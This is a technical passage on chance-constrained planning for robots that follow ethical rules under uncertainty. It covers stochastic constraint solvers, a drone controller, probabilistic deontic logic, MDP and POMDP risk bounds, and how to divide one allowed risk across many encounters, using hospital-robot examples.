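choose *enter*; chance *awake*; chance *consent*: Pr(not *enter*, or both *awake* and *consent*) ≥ θ.

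With a check, only the order changes:

chance *awake*; choose *enter*; chance *consent*: Pr(not *enter*, or both *awake* and *consent*) ≥ θ.

The formula is the same in both lines. Moving *awake* ahead of *enter* lets the robot use what it has seen, which reduces the rate of breaches from 33.5% to 3.5%.

### How the solver avoids checking every case

A tree with many variables has too many leaves to list, so solvers skip the parts that can't affect the answer. For example, under a 4% bound, a policy must avoid a breach with a probability of at least 96%. To test the policy of entering without looking, the solver first tries the case in which the patient is asleep, which has a probability of 30% and makes entering a breach. Even with no breaches in the remaining cases, the policy would comply only 70% of the time, so the solver rejects it without considering consent.

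Under the policy of looking first, the asleep case contributes its full 30% because the robot stays out. The awake case has a probability of 70% and must contribute at least 66 percentage points more, so the robot must keep the rule at least 0.66/0.7 = 94.3% of the time within that case. Valid consent alone provides 95%, so the threshold is certain to be met and the solver can stop without examining what happens when consent is invalid.

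Walsh also tested forward checking. After each assignment, the solver deletes any values of later variables that would break a constraint. It also tracks how much probability remains for each chance variable, and turns back if too little is left to reach the threshold. On the publisher's problem over five quarters, forward checking visited 2.6 million points of the tree, compared with 16 million for the basic search, but each extra quarter still multiplied the work by roughly 25.

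That growth reflects the difficulty of the problem itself. Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by the time or memory they require, and call a problem complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. *Initial Experiments in Stochastic Satisfiability* (Littman, 1999) explains how a problem's class depends on how its choices and chances are arranged.

| Question about the formula | Complete for |
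|---|---|
| Can some set of choices satisfy it, with no chance involved? | NP |
| With no choices left, does it hold with at least the threshold probability? | PP |
| Can one set of choices, made before any chance, reach the threshold? | NP^PP |
| Can choices that alternate with chances reach the threshold? | PSPACE |

For NP problems, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly. Solving a PP problem means determining whether a large enough share of all cases satisfies the formula, so checking even a single finished plan can require an enormous count. NP^PP problems involve guessing a plan and then checking it with such a count. PSPACE contains every problem that can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Each class contains the ones before it. Entering without looking belongs to NP^PP, and looking first belongs to PSPACE.

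These classes describe the worst case, and typical problems can rank differently. Littman solved 1,000 random formulas with 20 variables each at various lengths and thresholds. The hardest were those with only chance variables, although their class is the second lowest. For a choice variable, the solver can ignore the second option once the first is good enough, but for a chance variable it usually has to evaluate both outcomes and add the results. A rule that depends on many uncertain facts can therefore be slow to evaluate even if the robot has only one decision to make.

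Later solvers extended the method. *Scenario-based Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2009) treats every path through the tree as an ordinary constraint problem, which conventional solvers can handle, and reports much better performance on the publisher's problem. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) generalises chance constraints to events joined by complex logic, such as "this or both of those". Walsh's variables could take only a finite number of values, but *Solving Stochastic Constraints by Oracle-based Gradient Descent and Interval Arithmetic* (2026) handles formulas over continuous quantities and looks for the choice that makes the formula most likely to hold.

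### Breaches per visit and breaches per entry

The robot that looks first breaks the rule on 3.5% of all visits, so it meets a 4% bound on breaches per visit. But it enters on only 70% of visits, so it breaks the rule on 5% of entries (3.5/70) and does not meet a 4% bound on breaches per entry.

| Policy | Breaches per visit | Breaches per entry |
|---|---|---|
| Enter without looking | 33.5% | 33.5% |
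| Enter if the patient is awake | 3.5% | 5% |
| Enter if the patient is awake and confirms consent | 1.75% | 2.6% |

In the last row, the robot asks awake patients at the door to confirm their consent. The row assumes that asking reveals half of the invalid consents and never leads the robot to turn away a patient whose consent is valid. This policy meets the 4% bound on either reading.

The hospital can use the overall figure per visit to estimate how many breaches a round of deliveries will cause. But this figure is a poor measure of how well any one patient is protected, because it falls whenever more patients are asleep. At night, with only 20% awake, the robot that looks first would breach the rule on 1% of visits, although a patient whose room it enters would still face a 5% risk. An operator could also lower the overall figure by sending the robot to more rooms that it will not enter.

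An overall bound can also permit deliberate breaches. At 3.5%, the robot is half a percentage point below the limit. If its only goal is to make more deliveries, the best policy uses up that margin by entering one in every 60 rooms where it can see that the patient is asleep. This brings the total to exactly 4%, which satisfies the constraint. A conditional bound, applied per entry, limits such breaches but still averages over different kinds of entry. To rule them out, the hospital has to apply the bound separately to each situation the robot can tell apart. Entering a room where the patient is visibly asleep then violates the bound, because the probability of breach is 100%.

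Solvers can handle the conditional version with a small change. The requirement that at most 4% of entries are breaches is equivalent to

Pr(robot enters and breaks the rule) ≤ 0.04 × Pr(robot enters).

Both sides are sums over the leaves of the tree. For the robot that looks first, the left side is 3.5% and the right side is 2.8%, so the policy fails.

All these figures assume that wakefulness and consent are independent. If consent were instead valid for 93% of awake patients and nearly all sleeping ones, the average would still be 95%, but looking first would lead to a breach on 4.9% of visits, above the bound on either reading. Walsh suggests replacing dependent variables with a single variable that covers every combination of their values, which works when there are only a few. The basic method also assumes that decisions do not change the odds, which would be wrong if the robot's arrival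 woke the patient.

### The Constitutional Controller

A moving machine needs such probabilities for every place it might go. *The Constitutional Controller* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2025) presents CoCo, a controller that computes them for a small drone. Its rules form a probabilistic logic program, which combines facts that have probabilities attached with rules for drawing conclusions from them. On the test course, the drone complies if it does not fly over red blocks, keeps a safety distance from yellow blocks, and flies slower than 0.8 m/s over green blocks.

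The block positions come from a map that may be wrong. To represent the errors, the software makes many copies of the map and randomly shifts or distorts the features in each. For any location, it can measure the distance to the nearest yellow block in every copy and summarise the distances as a bell curve.

The solver finds every combination of facts in which the drone complies, multiplies the probabilities of the facts within each combination, and adds up the products. In a simplified example without yellow blocks, a location has a 20% probability of being over a red block and a 10% probability of being over a green one, and the drone has a 90% probability of being below the speed limit. The three facts are independent, and the drone complies in three combinations of them.

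| Over red? | Over green? | Below the limit? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 64.8% |
| No | No | No | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 7.2% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 7.2% |

The total, 79.2%, is the probability of compliance at this location. This is the same calculation as adding up the successful leaves of Walsh's tree.

CoCo also allows for the drone's own inaccuracy, which Kohaut and colleagues call doubt. They flew the drone along set paths, recorded how far it strayed, and trained a neural network to predict the spread of these errors from its speed, heading and controller settings. The software then averages the probability of compliance over all the places the drone might be when it aims for a given point. The errors are larger at high speed, so a narrow gap between blocks becomes a worse route.

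In the experiment, the drone flew back and forth between two landing pads. It could take a short, risky route through the middle, a medium route with a speed limit, or a long route without restrictions. Kohaut and colleagues compared CoCo with an earlier planner that used the same rules and map but ignored uncertainty. Each planner made 45 flights, 15 at each of three speeds. The earlier planner always chose the short route and crashed 11 times, all at the highest speed. CoCo changed its route according to the speed and never crashed.

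At the highest speed, the earlier planner crashed in 11 of 15 flights and CoCo in none, a difference too large to put down to luck. But 15 flights without a crash don't establish that CoCo's crash rate is low, since the true rate could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. CoCo's caution also led it to avoid the short route at the middle speed, although the earlier planner completed all its flights there.

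CoCo computes the probability of a breach but does not enforce a bound on it. Its planner chooses the route that minimises a total combining travel time with a penalty of −α log P at each point, where P is the probability of compliance and α is a weight. This is a soft constraint, except where P is zero and the penalty is infinite. Kohaut and colleagues acknowledge that the weights affect the drone's behaviour and may need recalibrating for each new setting.

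The software can also recompute the probability during a flight and start an emergency routine if the probability falls below a set value, but by then the drone is already running the risk. A designer could turn CoCo into a chance-constrained planner by removing every combination of position and speed for which P is below 1 − ε before searching for a route. This would limit the risk at each point, though not over a whole flight.

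### Uncertainty about the rule itself

The probabilities in the room example and the drone study are about facts, but designers may also be unsure what the rule is. In *Probabilistic Deontic Logics for Reasoning about Uncertain Norms*, de Wit, Doder and Meyer (2023) consider a machine that learns norms by watching people. In a library, one learner might conclude that talking is forbidden, while another might see people chatting at the checkout counter and conclude the opposite.

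Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. De Wit and colleagues combine it with a logic of probability, so that they can write "the probability that one is obliged to be quiet is at least 0.9" as

w(O*q*) ≥ 0.9.

Here *q* stands for people being quiet, O for "it is obligatory that", and w for the probability of what follows. A model of this logic consists of several possible states, each with its own obligations and probability. In their example, four states have probabilities of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. Quiet is obligatory in all but the last, so the probability of the obligation is 90%. Without the O, the formula would mean that people are in fact quiet with a probability of at least 90%. In a noisy library with a strict rule, the formula with the O could be true and the one without it false.

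The two kinds of uncertainty also behave differently over time. Suppose the hospital's designers think there is a 90% chance that consent given on admission covers every later delivery, and a 10% chance that the patient must consent again each time. The robot looks first and relies on the admission record. On the first reading, it breaches the rule on 3.5% of visits. On the second, every entry is a breach, and the robot enters on 70% of visits. The weighted average is about 10%, but the hospital would not see that rate. Over 1,000 visits, it would see about 35 breaches if the first reading is right, or about 700 if the second is.

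De Wit and colleagues' logic does not express a chance constraint. In the simpler of their two systems, a formula can give the probability of an obligation, but the obligation operator O can't apply to a statement about probability, so the system has no formula for "It is obligatory that the probability of a breach is at most 4%". The logic does keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart, with little added computation. Deciding whether a formula in the simpler system can be true is in PSPACE, no harder than for ordinary deontic logic.

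A designer who has to act before anyone settles what the rule means can require the 4% bound to hold under each reading, rather than on average across readings. The hospital robot would then have to ask for consent at the door on every visit, in a way that catches more invalid consents than a glance at the record does.

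## Plans made of many steps

A delivery round consists of hundreds of decisions, and each one affects what the robot faces next. If it waits for a corridor to clear, it may reach the lift just as visiting hours end. Planners usually represent a task like this as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward for each step. Its solution is a policy, which gives an action for each state.

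### Counting how often the robot takes each action

Suppose the robot comes to a busy corridor. It can squeeze past the people there, with a 2.5% risk of breaking the one-metre rule, or it can wait a minute. After each minute of waiting, there is a 50% chance that the corridor is clear and the robot drives on safely. Otherwise it faces the same choice again. The hospital allows a 1% risk for the whole passage.

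The planner works with occupancy measures, which are the expected numbers of times that the robot takes each action in each state. Let w be the expected number of waits and p the expected number of squeezes. The robot faces the busy corridor once at the start and again after half of its waits, and each time it either waits or squeezes past. Therefore

w + p = 1 + 0.5w.

The risk is 0.025p, so the 1% bound requires p ≤ 0.4. The equation rearranges to w = 2(1 − p), so the largest allowed p gives the shortest wait, 1.2 minutes on average. The robot then faces the busy corridor 1.6 times on average and squeezes past 0.4 times, so its policy is to squeeze past with probability 25% each time. A robot that always waited would wait two minutes on average.

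For any number of states, the problem is to

maximise Σ R(s, a) μ(s, a)

subject to Σₐ μ(s′, a) = d(s′) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) μ(s, a) for every state s′, and μ(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here μ(s, a) is the occupancy measure, R(s, a) is the reward, and d(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. Each equation sets the visits to a state equal to the starts there plus the arrivals. The discount factor γ is 1 in the corridor example. If it is below 1, a visit t steps ahead counts as γᵗ of a visit, which keeps the totals finite when a task has no end. Because every line is linear in μ, this is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently. A designer can add an ethical rule as another constraint if the rule is also linear in μ.

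### Three ethical theories as constraints

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), used this method to separate a machine's task from its ethics. The reward describes only the task. A "moral principle" classifies policies as moral or immoral, and the planner finds the best moral policy. They translated three ethical theories into constraints.

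According to divine command theory, an act is wrong if a divine entity forbids it. The program represents this as a list of forbidden states and rules out any action with a nonzero probability of leading to one. Because this is a hard constraint, a robot working among people may have no permitted action.

Virtue ethics judges an act by whether a virtuous person would do it in a similar situation. Svegliato and colleagues represent this with recorded examples of good conduct, and the machine may take an action in a given state only if one of the examples includes that action in that state. This rule also forbids good actions that nobody recorded. Svegliato and colleagues describe all three translations as simplified.

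The theory of prima facie duties holds that people have several basic duties, which can conflict. Here, each neglected duty incurs a penalty, and the expected total penalty must not exceed a set tolerance. Only this constraint allows a small risk.

Svegliato and colleagues define the "price of morality" as the largest loss of value, over all states, from following the best moral policy instead of the best policy overall. They measured it for a simulated car on three routes through a city. Each road had a 20% chance of heavy pedestrian traffic, and the car could drive at the speed limit, 10 mph below it, or 10 mph above it. The rewards depended on driving time.

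| Constraint | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: above the limit | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| Also forbidden: at the limit in heavy traffic | 21% | 22% | 28% |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16% | 17% | 24% |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| Virtue: cautious examples | 21% | 22% | 28% |
| Virtue: also avoid highways and crowded places | 41% | 94% | 30% |

The second and fifth rows match because, under both constraints, the fastest permitted way to drive is at the speed limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic. The last row doesn't fit the published definition of the virtue constraint, under which extra examples can only permit more actions and so should not raise the price. In the simulation, avoiding highways evidently acted as a further restriction.

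They also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program a moral requirement for a car in two ways. The requirement was that the car drive too fast for the traffic at most once per trip on average, and never exceed the limit in heavy traffic. When the experts stated duties and a tolerance, every resulting policy met the requirement with the least possible delay. When they adjusted the rewards instead, most policies were either too slow or broke the requirement. Programming the duties took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for the rewards. The study was small, and the requirement set a limit on an average, which is exactly what the duty constraint expresses.

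### Expected penalties and probabilities

A limit on the average number of breaches differs from a limit on the probability of a breach. A car that may break a rule at most once per trip on average could break it twice on half of its trips. Two hospital robots can have the same expected number of breaches but very different probabilities of committing any.

| Robot | Breaches | Expected count per run | Probability of any breach |
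|---|---|---|---|
| A | One breach in 1% of runs | 0.01 | 1% |
| B | Ten breaches in 0.1% of runs | 0.01 | 0.1% |

The expected count can still serve as a cautious substitute, in the same way as the convex approximations for a single action. The number of breaches in a run is never below a score of 1 for any breach and 0 for none, so

Pr(at least one breach) ≤ expected number of breaches.

A planner that keeps the expected number of breaches at or below 0.01 therefore keeps the probability of at least one breach at or below 1%. For robot B, the expected number is ten times that probability. The hospital may still prefer to limit the expected number if each breach affects another patient, but it should then state that this is the quantity it is limiting.

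Discounting invalidates this inequality. Svegliato and colleagues define the total penalty without a discount, but the constraint they solve uses discounted occupancy measures. With a discount factor of 0.95, a breach at step 50 counts as 0.077 of a breach. A plan with a 10% probability of a breach at that step has a discounted count of 0.0077, so it passes a limit of 0.01 even though its risk is ten times the intended maximum. The planner can also satisfy the limit by postponing a breach instead of avoiding it.

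Designers can bound the probability itself by adding a flag to the state that records whether the robot has already broken the rule. Each original state becomes two, one with the flag down and one with it up. The flag goes up at the first breach and stays up, so the expected number of times it goes up is simply the probability of a breach. This number is also a sum of undiscounted occupancy measures, each multiplied by the probability that the action causes the first breach, so the chance constraint is linear:

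Σ μ(s, flag down, a) × Pr(breach | s, a) ≤ ε.

*Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) gets the same result by ending the mission at the first failure and assigning that failure a cost of 1. The corridor example needed no flag because the robot squeezes past at most once.

The flag doubles the number of states. Ten rules with separate bounds require up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies of each state, although one joint bound on all ten needs only one flag. If the designer wants to discount rewards but not risk, they cannot use the same occupancy measures for both. For a task of at most 50 steps, the designer can solve this by including the step number in the state, which multiplies the number of states by up to 50.

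A running total can replace the flag. In *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018) add the payoff so far to the state. They can then maximise the average payoff while limiting the probability that the total falls below a threshold. A hospital could similarly keep a count of breaches to limit the probability of more than three in a round.

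Once a plain flag has recorded a breach, further breaches do not change the probability, so the constraint gives a robot that has bumped into one patient no reason to avoid hitting another. Ending the mission solves this for a wrecked vehicle, but the robot still has to get back to its charging room. The designer can add a limit on the expected number of breaches, or a separate rule for what the robot must do after a breach.

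### When the robot can't see everything

So far the robot has always known which state it was in, but on a ward it often doesn't, because a curtain can hide someone standing right next to the robot. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this uncertainty by adding observations that give only partial evidence about the state. The robot keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it after every action and observation.

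Suppose there is a 10% probability that someone is standing behind a curtain, so close that driving past would break the one-metre rule. The robot's microphone detects such a person 80% of the time and never gives a false alarm. After one silent check, the probability that someone is there falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%.

After a second, independent silent check, the probability that driving past would break the rule is 0.44%. If the robot then drives past, it never finds out whether it broke the rule, so its belief at later steps must still include a 0.44% probability that it did.

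Ayton and Williams define execution risk as the probability that the robot will enter a failure state later, given its history so far and its policy. When the robot can't see everything, the risk must also cover a breach that may already have happened. From a belief b, it is

er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × Σ Pr(o) er(b_o).

Here r(b) is the probability that the robot is in breach now, and the sum runs over the possible next observations o. Pr(o) and the updated belief b_o are both conditional on no breach so far, so the formula doesn't count any run twice.

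After the curtain, the robot approaches a doorway. There is a 90% chance that its camera image will be clear, which leaves a further risk of 0.2%, and a 10% chance that it will be blurred, which leaves a further risk of 3%. The execution risk is 0.44% + 99.56% × (0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 3%) = 0.92%, just within a 1% bound.

In *RAO*, Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) derived execution risk for POMDPs and introduced RAO*, a search algorithm that uses it. According to *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Khonji, Dias and Seneviratne, 2019), the search starts from the current belief and builds a graph of possible actions, the observations that could follow, and the resulting beliefs. An optimistic estimate of future reward steers the search towards promising plans. An estimate of future risk, which is never higher than the true risk, lets it discard dangerous plans early.

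Suppose a manoeuvre at the doorway has a risk of at least 6% after a blurred image. Even if everything else were perfectly safe, the total risk would be at least 0.44% + 99.56% × 0.1 × 6% = 1.04%, so the search discards it, just as the solver for the room rule rejected entering without looking. A manoeuvre with a 5% risk passes this test, but its total is 1.12% once the search includes the 0.2% risk after a clear image. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023) points out this weakness of pruning in RAO*. Actions that are not pruned can still violate the bound, so the solver has to check each of them again.

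### Stopping the search early

A robot in traffic or on a ward often needs a plan before the search is complete. Chatterjee and colleagues showed with a small example that stopping RAO* early can be dangerous. The bound on risk was 2/3, and the search had not yet explored one of the states. It optimistically estimated that state's risk as zero, so the best plan appeared to have a risk of 1/4. But every deterministic plan with the same second action has a risk of 3/4, because the unexplored state adds 1/2.

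The solver can discard plans using an optimistic estimate of risk, but to approve one, it needs an estimate that is never too low. Chatterjee and colleagues' algorithm starts with a risk estimate of 100% and lowers it only as it finds courses of events that meet the requirement. *Vulcan* instead replaces the overall bound with a stricter condition on each possible history. The solver can test one history without knowing the rest of the plan, and if every history passes, the whole plan meets the bound.

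This separation makes very large problems manageable. Ayton and Williams found a plan for a problem with about 3.5 × 10¹³ states in three minutes. On problems small enough to solve exactly, their plans were on average a few percent worse than the best ones. But in large problems, the solver may explore unlikely outcomes only part of the way, so the bound covers fewer future steps for those outcomes.

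*Vulcan* also lets the allowed risk rise with the expected reward. Ayton and Williams give the example of an underwater vehicle on Jupiter's moon Europa that should go near obstacles only for valuable samples. If the bound for an ethical rule worked this way, a valuable enough delivery could permit extra risk to patients, as it could under a soft constraint. The designer can prevent that by keeping the bound constant.

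According to *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024), existing solvers that can be stopped at any time still did not reliably ensure safety. Some newer planners simplify the search. In *Online Hybrid-Belief POMDP with Coupled Semantic-Geometric Models* (2025), a robot is unsure what kinds of object surround it, and each kind has its own unsafe area. The robot considers a set of short paths, estimates the probability that each is safe, and takes the best path with a probability of at least 95%. If there is none, it stops. The robot chose different paths depending on how the probability was estimated, so how well the 95% threshold limits risk depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

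*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no test for a breach with a score for each action, which is the average cost over the worst share of the states the robot might be in. The score accounts for how bad an outcome is as well as how likely it is, and designers can add it to an existing planner by changing only how the planner computes costs. But the score works as a soft constraint, so it does not cap the probability of a breach.

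### Plans that use chance

Suppose the robot can reach a ward in 20 minutes by a route with a 3% risk of a breach, or in 40 minutes by a route with none. Under a 1% bound, the robot has to take the slow route if it must always take the same one. If it can choose at random, it can take the fast route with probability 1/3, which gives an overall risk of 1%.

| Policy | Average time | Overall risk | Risk on a fast-route trip |
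|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 40 min | 0% | – |
| Fast one time in three | 33.3 min | 1% | 3% |
| Always fast | 20 min | 3% | 3% |

Linear programs produce such policies because they always have a best solution with at most as many nonzero variables as constraints. With one balance equation for each state and one risk bound, that solution can use a second action in at most one state. In the busy corridor, the robot had to choose at random between squeezing past and waiting.

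But the robot knows the result of its draw before it sets out. If it draws the fast route, people along that route face a 3% risk, three times the bound, and safe trips on other days don't lower that risk. The problem comes from averaging over trips rather than from the random draw, because a fixed rota that used the fast route every third day would raise the same objection. If the hospital wants the bound to hold for each trip once the robot has chosen its route, the robot can't use the fast route.

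Ayton and Williams prefer deterministic policies because people can interpret and repeat them more easily, and because randomised ones are hard to carry out reliably when several machines must coordinate. But deterministic policies are harder to find. The problem is NP-complete, whereas solution time grows at most polynomially with the size of the MDP when random choices are allowed. Chatterjee and colleagues also note that the best deterministic policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best randomised one. Sometimes a policy can use elapsed time instead of a random choice. In the busy corridor, the robot could wait two minutes and then squeeze past if people are still there. Its average wait would be 1.5 minutes instead of 1.2, with a risk of about 0.6%.

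*Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (Arief, Akarma and Irfan, 2026) gives an example of averaging in a planner that learns. A simulated robot crosses a warehouse either through a zone where people pick goods or by a longer route around it. The robot finds routes with Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for shortest paths, and adds a penalty of −λ log(1 − p) for each move with a contact probability of p. Kohaut and colleagues' drone controller used a similar logarithmic penalty, but its designers had to choose the weight. This robot adjusts the weight λ itself, raising it after a run with a contact and lowering it slightly after a run without one.

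Arief and colleagues tested budgets from 30% down to 2%. The mean contact rate fell from 26.8% to 1.1% and stayed within each budget, while the average cost of a trip rose from 22.4 to 34.0. At intermediate budgets, though, the contact rate on individual test maps could exceed the limit. The weight kept rising and falling, so the robot alternated between the risky route and the safe one and met its budget only on average over time. Alternating also gave it a lower cost than any single deterministic policy within the budget (25.49 against 29.35 in one comparison), because no deterministic route had a contact rate close to the limit.

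The robot raises its penalty only after it has touched someone. This harms no one in a simulation, but in a hospital the tuning would have to finish before the robot was used around patients.

### Certain breaches in unlikely branches

A plan can also meet a bound on its average risk even if the robot is sure to break the rule in some possible futures, just as the bound per visit let the robot enter a few rooms where it could see that the patient was asleep. Suppose the hospital lift is out of order on 1% of trips, and the robot then takes the quickest alternative, through a packed waiting room where it is sure to come within a metre of someone. If the plan is otherwise safe, its overall risk is exactly 1% and it meets the bound, even though the robot can predict the breach each time it turns into the waiting room.

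Zhitnikov and Indelman trace this to the way a chance constraint combines futures in which the robot will have observed different things. The remedy is again to apply the bound separately to each situation, which here means every point the robot could reach:

er(h) ≤ ε for every history h without a breach so far.

With the lift out of order, driving through the waiting room then has a risk of 100% and is forbidden. If the robot can safely wait two hours for a repair instead of taking the five-minute route through the waiting room, the average trip lengthens by only about 1.2 minutes.

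The stricter bound can also leave no plan at all. Suppose waiting by the broken lift carries a 3% risk because people crowd past. Since the lift fails on only 1% of days, this adds just 0.03 percentage points to the overall risk, but it breaks a 1% bound at that point. If there is no better option there, the robot cannot start any trip that could end up at a broken lift, so it would have to avoid the lift even on days when it works.

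Zhitnikov and Indelman write that RAO* deals with part of the problem by enforcing the bound from each belief at which the plan continues. A solver that does this can reject the plan that would be best if the bound applied only at the start. This may help explain a disagreement about RAO*. Santana and colleagues describe its policies as optimal among deterministic ones, but Khonji and colleagues say that it does not always return optimal solutions and gives no limit on how far they fall short of the optimum.

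Zhitnikov and Indelman propose a different constraint with two thresholds. At each moment, the robot must believe that its probability of being safe is at least δ, and this condition must hold throughout the run with a probability of at least 1 − ε. With δ at 99% and ε at zero, the robot could never knowingly enter the waiting room. In their simulations, planning was much faster with this constraint than with a chance-constrained baseline, and the collision results were similar. But the constraint checks each moment separately, so the total risk over a run of 50 moments at 99% each could be much higher than 1%.

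NASA JPL, which operates planetary rovers, has developed a solver for what it calls recursively constrained POMDPs, with explicit guarantees on both reward and constraint satisfaction. It later extended this work to goals written in logic. For example, a rover must have at least a set probability of completing its scientific work and then leaving a shadowed area without running out of power.

### Obligations written in logic

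Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also use logic, but to state what a machine ought to do. In one example, a drone carries hazardous biological material to a hospital in high wind, and the shortest route passes near a playground. They write its obligation as

⊗[drone s-stit: P≥0.75(never over the playground)].

The symbol ⊗ means "ought", and "s-stit" means that the drone has a strategy that sees to what follows. This logic can express an obligation about a probability, which De Wit and colleagues' simpler logic could not.

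In this logic, a machine ought to bring something about if every policy that maximises its expected reward does so. Obligations depend on the rewards, so a drone rewarded only for speed has no obligation to avoid the playground. The software finds the best policy for the given rewards and checks whether that policy satisfies the formula. On a model with 50,000 states, the check took about 25 seconds.

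If the check fails, the designers can modify the policy. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried several ways of adjusting it in small steps. The drone's best unconstrained policy had an expected utility of 142 but nearly always took it over the playground. Optimizing for utility and safety together raised the probability of avoiding the playground to almost 100%, but utility fell below 110. They got a better balance by optimizing for safety whenever that probability was below 75% and for utility whenever it was above. Utility then settled near 120 while the probability moved up and down around the 75% threshold. Because the probability can end slightly below the threshold, designers still have to check the final policy.

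In another experiment, a shield around a learning agent blocked every action that would violate the agent's obligation. The agent broke no rules during training, but it didn't learn to avoid breaking them. When it had learned only from rewards, its probability of following the rule without the shield was below 20% on average, so the shield would have to stay on during use.

The logic can also state what a machine ought to do after it has broken a rule, which philosophers call a contrary-to-duty obligation. A chance constraint with a flag does not specify this. If the drone fails in its duty to head for a checkpoint and slips towards the playground, it ought to return to the start with a probability of at least 60%. The hospital robot could have an obligation to stop and alert a nurse after touching a patient.

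Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, aim for a stronger guarantee. Their algorithm starts with a policy whose probability of success meets the required threshold. It then goes through the states one by one and switches to a more rewarding action if the probability of success from that state stays above the threshold. They state a theorem that, without random exploration, the resulting policy always meets the constraint and no change to a single action can improve it.

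The test at each state is not enough to ensure this. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and the robot reaches a side room half of the time and fails otherwise. One action in the side room always succeeds, so with it the overall probability of success is 50%. Another action there brings more reward but succeeds only 60% of the time. It passes the test in that state because 60% is above the threshold, but choosing it lowers the probability of success from the start to 30%. Designers can catch the error by solving one more set of linear equations to compute the finished policy's probability of success from the start.

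## Dividing one allowed risk among many acts and agents

A plan can pass a risk test at every step and still be too risky as a whole. When the hospital robot plans to pass people at a distance of 1.70 m, it has a 1% risk of coming within a metre of each one. If it passes twenty people a day and their sways are independent, the risk of at least one breach in a day is 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2%. If five such robots pass a hundred people a day between them, the risk rises to 63.4%. Moral philosophers discuss the same problem in the Two Skiers case, in which each of two acts stays below a threshold of risk but the pair exceeds it.

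### From one encounter to a whole day

If the hospital wants the 1% to cover a whole day, it needs a joint chance constraint, with one bound for all twenty encounters. The exact probability depends on how the encounters affect each other, but Boole's inequality gives an upper limit that holds in every case:

Pr(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ Pr(A₁) + Pr(A₂) + … + Pr(Aₙ).

Here Aᵢ is a breach in encounter i. The sum on the right is the expected number of breaches in a day, even if the encounters are connected, because each encounter adds its own probability of a breach. As with the breaches in a single run, the probability of at least one breach can't exceed the expected number.

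So if each of the twenty encounters has a risk of at most 1%/20 = 0.05%, the risk for the day is at most 1%. The margin formula then gives a planned distance of 1 + 0.3 × 3.29 = 1.99 m, 29 cm more than before.

| What the 1% covers | Encounters | Risk allowed for each | Planned distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One encounter | 1 | 1% | 1.70 m |
| One robot's day | 20 | 0.05% | 1.99 m |
| A day for five robots | 100 | 0.01% | 2.12 m |
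| One robot's year | 7,300 | 0.00014% | 2.41 m |

The distance grows slowly, but the last row relies on the bell curve accurately describing sways that occur about once in 730,000 encounters. At twenty encounters a day, the robot would take a century to have that many.

### When breaches share a cause

Boole's inequality is nearly exact for rare, independent breaches. With twenty independent risks of 0.05%, the true risk for the day is 0.995%, compared with Boole's bound of 1%. A robot that knew the encounters were independent could reduce its planned distance by less than half a millimetre.

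The result is very different if all the breaches have one cause. Suppose people walk perfectly straight, but the robot's distance sensor has an error with a standard deviation of 0.3 m that stays the same all day. The robot then comes too close either to all twenty people or to none. At 1.99 m, the risk for the day is 0.05%, a twentieth of what the hospital allows, and a distance of 1.70 m would have been enough.

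Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, report that the share of the allowed risk wasted by the inequality ranges from zero, when no two breaches can happen together, to (N − 1)/N, when N breaches always happen together. They expect little waste in most practical problems, since a vehicle that hits one obstacle usually doesn't hit another. That may not apply to software, because *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) reports positively correlated errors between the steps of security agents built on language models.

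For two breaches with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the exact formula is

Pr(A₁ or A₂) = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ − ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If both probabilities are 1%, Boole's inequality gives an upper bound of 2%. The true figure is 1.99% with no correlation and about 1.5% with a correlation of 0.5. A designer who relies on the 1.5% figure has to be sure of the correlation, because overestimating it would understate the risk.

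At 1.99 m, the faulty sensor causes bad days less often than sway would, but on each of those days the robot comes too close to twenty people. A joint constraint counts all twenty cases as a single event.

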